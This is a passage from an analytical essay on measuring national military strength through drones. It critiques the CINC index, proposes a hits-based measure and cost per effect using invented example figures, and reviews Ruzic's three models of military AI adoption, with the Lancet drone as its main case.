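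They also show a very different gap between countries than the model comparisons do. The latest Vibrancy scores are 78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China and 21.59 for India, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. The score combines investment, education, legislation and much else, and different weights would give a different ratio, so an American score more than twice China's doesn't mean that American AI is twice as capable.

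### What the steel age got right and wrong

Scholars have tried to measure national power with industrial statistics for decades. The best-known attempt is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which the political scientist J. David Singer created in 1963. It averages a country's share of the world total for six things:

- total population
- urban population
- iron and steel production
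- energy consumption
- military spending
- military personnel

CINC is useful because it applies the same formula to every country, and researchers can calculate it for wars long before anyone recorded GDP. It also counts steel and energy, which went into ships, tanks and shells, so a country that had more of them could usually replace its losses for longer. The case for counting drones likewise relies on the idea that greater productive capacity helps a country replace what it loses.

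Steel output counts a tonne the same whether it goes into a warship or a fence, and it doesn't measure whether the country can turn steel into military power. The Soviet Union was making more steel than the United States in the 1980s, shortly before it collapsed. Tellis, Bially and colleagues, in a study for the US Army published by RAND in 2000, note that some aggregate indicators had classified both the Soviet Union and Iraq as fairly significant powers. Iraq went on to lose the 1991 Gulf War within weeks.

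China also scored higher than the United States on CINC in 2007, by 19.9 percent to 14.2 percent, although the United States had a far richer economy and a much more advanced military. China's larger population and steel output account for much of its lead. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* concludes that CINC either underestimates the United States or overestimates China and the Soviet Union. Carnegie Endowment's *Methods of National Power Analysis* discusses the wider problem that power has many dimensions and researchers have to choose a few to count.

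Replacing steel with drones in the CINC index would repeat the mistake. If Ukraine made a third of the world's military drones, that component alone would add 5.6 percentage points to its score, more than Japan's entire 2007 score of 4.3. Ukraine is strong in ways that older measures left out, but it would be odd to rank it above Japan on drones alone.

Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, proposed measuring a country's net resources, which are what remains after it pays to feed, police and defend its own people. Gross measures such as GDP and the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) don't subtract these costs. The equivalent for drones is to subtract the units that never reach the army, fail on the way or miss.

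### A count of hits instead of drones

A simple adjusted measure multiplies four terms:

hits = units × share delivered × share that get through × hit rate

The count should cover only one type of drone, such as first-person-view (FPV) drones. Suppose, using invented figures, that Country A makes 1,000,000 drones and delivers 80 percent of them. Of those delivered, 25 percent get through jamming and interceptors, and half of those hit a target. Country B makes only 300,000 drones but does better at every later step.

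| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Drones made | 1,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Drones delivered | 800,000 (80%) | 270,000 (90%) |
| Drones that get through | 200,000 (25%) | 162,000 (60%) |
| Hits | 100,000 (50%) | 129,600 (80%) |

Country B makes fewer than a third as many drones but gets almost 30 percent more hits. AI guidance can raise the rates at the last two steps.

Estimates of how many drones hit their targets can easily count jamming losses twice. Joshi's figure of 15 to 20 percent for average Ukrainian pilots appears to be hits per launch, which already counts jammed drones as misses. If only a quarter of drones get through, a rate of 20 percent per launch means that 80 percent of those that get through hit their target. Multiplying the 25 percent that get through by the 20 percent hit rate would give 5 percent, a quarter of the correct figure.

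Errors in the terms also multiply. If each of Country A's four terms could be 20 percent too high or too low, the true number of hits could be anywhere from about 41,000 to 207,000. This fivefold range includes Country B's total. A ranking based on this measure would mean little unless the differences between countries were large or the data were good.

The terms also depend on each other and on the enemy. In the earlier example of 80 interceptors, 28 percent of the drones got through in an attack by 100, but 64 percent got through in an attack by 200. The same drones might do much better against an army with few interceptors. So the adjusted measure describes how one country's drones would perform against a particular opponent, and can't give each country a single score.

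### Adding foreign parts and redesign

Both countries might lose hits for reasons that the four terms leave out. Suppose Country B depends on a foreign supplier that cuts it off on the first day of a war. It has enough parts for three months at its normal rate and can make 20 percent of its usual output without that supplier. In the first year it would make:

300,000 × (3/12 + 0.2 × 9/12) = 120,000 drones

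At the same rates as before, these would produce 51,840 hits. Country A, which makes its own parts, would still get 100,000.

Time to redesign matters because the enemy adapts. Let w be the number of weeks before the enemy finds a countermeasure, r the number of weeks the drone maker needs to field an answer, and e the drone's effectiveness in the meantime, as a fraction of normal. Its average effectiveness is then:

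(w + e × r) / (w + r)

Davis estimated that each side in Ukraine often adapts in less than 12 weeks. This example therefore assumes that a drone is fully effective for 12 weeks (w = 12) before a countermeasure cuts its effectiveness to a quarter. If Country A needs four weeks to respond and Country B needs 36, Country A keeps about 81 percent of the hits it would have made without the countermeasure, and Country B keeps about 44 percent.

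| Case | Country A's hits | Country B's hits |
|---|---|---|
| Four terms only | 100,000 | 129,600 |
| Country B loses its foreign parts | 100,000 | 51,840 |
| Both face countermeasures | 81,250 | 56,700 |
| Country B loses its parts and both face countermeasures | 81,250 | 22,680 |

The ranking reverses in every case after the first. The reversal depends on the invented figures, and Country B could improve its position by stockpiling more parts. But the example shows that a country can have excellent drones and still be weaker than a count of expected hits suggests.

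### What we can observe in peacetime

The number of units is the easiest term to observe for countries that publish contracts and deliveries. The share delivered should be equally easy to observe, although the American tracker shows that drones can wait for inspection long after they arrive. China publishes neither figure, so the most important comparison would rest on estimates.

Trials can give a hit rate, but it is usually too high because the targets don't shoot back, the weather is often good and the organisers may not jam the drones. An armed force can reduce this bias by letting another unit jam and intercept the drones however it likes, which would also give a rough estimate of the share that get through. The real share would still depend on the enemy's defences, which neither side fully knows before a war, so it is the hardest of the four terms to observe.

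Analysts can partly observe dependence on foreign parts by taking drones apart, comparing customs records and surveying manufacturers. Tracing materials back through several suppliers is harder, especially since many companies don't know where their own chips come from.

An armed force could test time to redesign directly by introducing a new kind of jamming in an exercise, without warning the manufacturer, and counting the days until units had drones that worked against it. This would be a better test than asking companies how quickly they can adapt. The exercise would not reproduce the pressure of war, or perhaps some of the shortages, but governments could repeat it every year to see whether they were getting faster.

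### Cost per effect

The adjusted measure leaves out price. Dividing the price of a drone by the three rates gives the cost per hit. Only one in ten of the drones Country A makes hits a target, so if each drone costs $500, each hit costs $5,000. Country B gets about 43 hits from every 100 drones it makes, so it could pay up to $2,160 a drone without exceeding Country A's cost per hit.

In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, the US Army War College article that criticised American procurement metrics, Ruzic (2026) proposes a broader version called cost per effect. It divides a programme's total cost by its confirmed battlefield effects, such as targets destroyed or missions accomplished. Ruzic wants programme managers to report it alongside accuracy and reliability for every system that uses AI.

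The article's example compares a $30 million MQ-9 Reaper, a large reusable drone, with a $30,000 loitering munition. If the Reaper destroys 100 targets, the cost is $300,000 per target. If each loitering munition destroys one, the cost per target is a tenth as much. The munitions would have to miss nine times out of ten to cost as much per target as the Reaper.

But the comparison leaves out the cost of the Reaper's missiles, fuel and crew, which makes the Reaper look cheaper than it is. It also favours the munition by ignoring surveillance, the Reaper's main job. The two kinds of drone often work together. In January 2026 a Russian Lancet destroyed a Gepard anti-aircraft gun after a reconnaissance drone supplied its coordinates, so counting only the Lancet's price would understate the cost of the strike.

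Someone also has to decide how much each effect is worth. Destroying a radar that protects a city matters more than destroying a truck, but both count as one target. Ukraine's points system awards more points for some targets than others. An armed force could weight cost per effect the same way, but it would have to keep adjusting the values as its needs changed. Units might also favor whichever targets earned the most.

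Cost per effect is more useful for choosing between weapons than for ranking countries. A country with only ten excellent drones could have a very low cost per effect and almost no military power. To estimate what its army could achieve, we would also need to know the army's budget and how many drones the country's factories could supply at that cost.

Cost per effect is also hard to measure in peacetime. Ruzic accepts that it "remains theoretical" without battlefield measurements, and proposes standing agreements to test American weapons in Ukraine and other allied countries at war. This is sensible because the data would be much better than a test range could provide. But the data would still describe fighting against Russia's defences, and a drone that is cheap and effective near Kharkiv may not be cheap or effective over the Taiwan Strait.

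### Three ways of adopting military AI

Ruzic uses these metrics to explain why countries with weaker technology might adapt faster. The article distinguishes three models of adoption:

- **Compliance-optimised acquisition**, which describes the United States and its NATO allies. Officials try to remove risk through testing, certification and audits before a weapon enters service, which typically takes five to ten years.
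- **Battlefield-validated iteration**, which describes Russia. Manufacturers send imperfect weapons to the front and change them within weeks in response to what operators report.
- **Systematically extractive integration**, which describes China. The state moves commercial AI into military use through permanent channels, sets technical standards itself and supports the industry whether or not there is a war.

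Ruzic argues that constraint can make an army more lethal. Sanctions pushed Russia towards cheap weapons that it could improve quickly, while Western armed forces had enough money to keep buying complicated ones. The main evidence is the Lancet drone. Open-source trackers had recorded roughly 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024, and Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7 percent.

That claim probably overstates the Lancet's success, because Russia has good reason to publish videos of hits and withhold those of misses. The drone's price is also uncertain. Ruzic puts it at $30,000 to $35,000 and CSIS at $50,000. Still, the Lancet looks cost-effective even on unfavourable assumptions. At $50,000 per drone and half the claimed hit rate, each hit would cost about $129,000, and many of the targets were worth millions.

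This shows that the Lancet was a good weapon, but not that constraint caused its success. Many countries under sanctions have not produced anything comparable, and Russia had an existing drone industry and access to smuggled Western chips. Ruzic partly allows for this by distinguishing shortages that cut off essential technology from pressures that make an army choose speed and low cost.

There is less evidence for the Chinese model. Ruzic infers it from public policies, military writing and exercises, because outsiders can't see how China's military institutions make decisions. China has fought no recent war in which anyone could measure its cost per effect. A system that looks fast on paper could have its own delays, especially if officers are afraid to report failures.

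Ruzic treats Ukraine separately as a wartime system. Donors pay for urgent needs within days, Brave1 moves commercial technology to the front within weeks, and programmers work close to the units that use their software. Small companies, volunteers and soldiers do much of the development together. Ruzic argues that other countries can copy some of these methods but can't recreate the danger that makes Ukrainians accept the risks.

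So redesign times in Ukraine poorly predict those in a country at peace. Western purchasing can be much faster than the five to ten years that Ruzic calls typical, as LUCAS showed, though LUCAS copied a proven design. Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, has called for cutting procurement from six years to two, but two years is still longer than the six to 18 months that Ruzic gives for an adversary to adapt.
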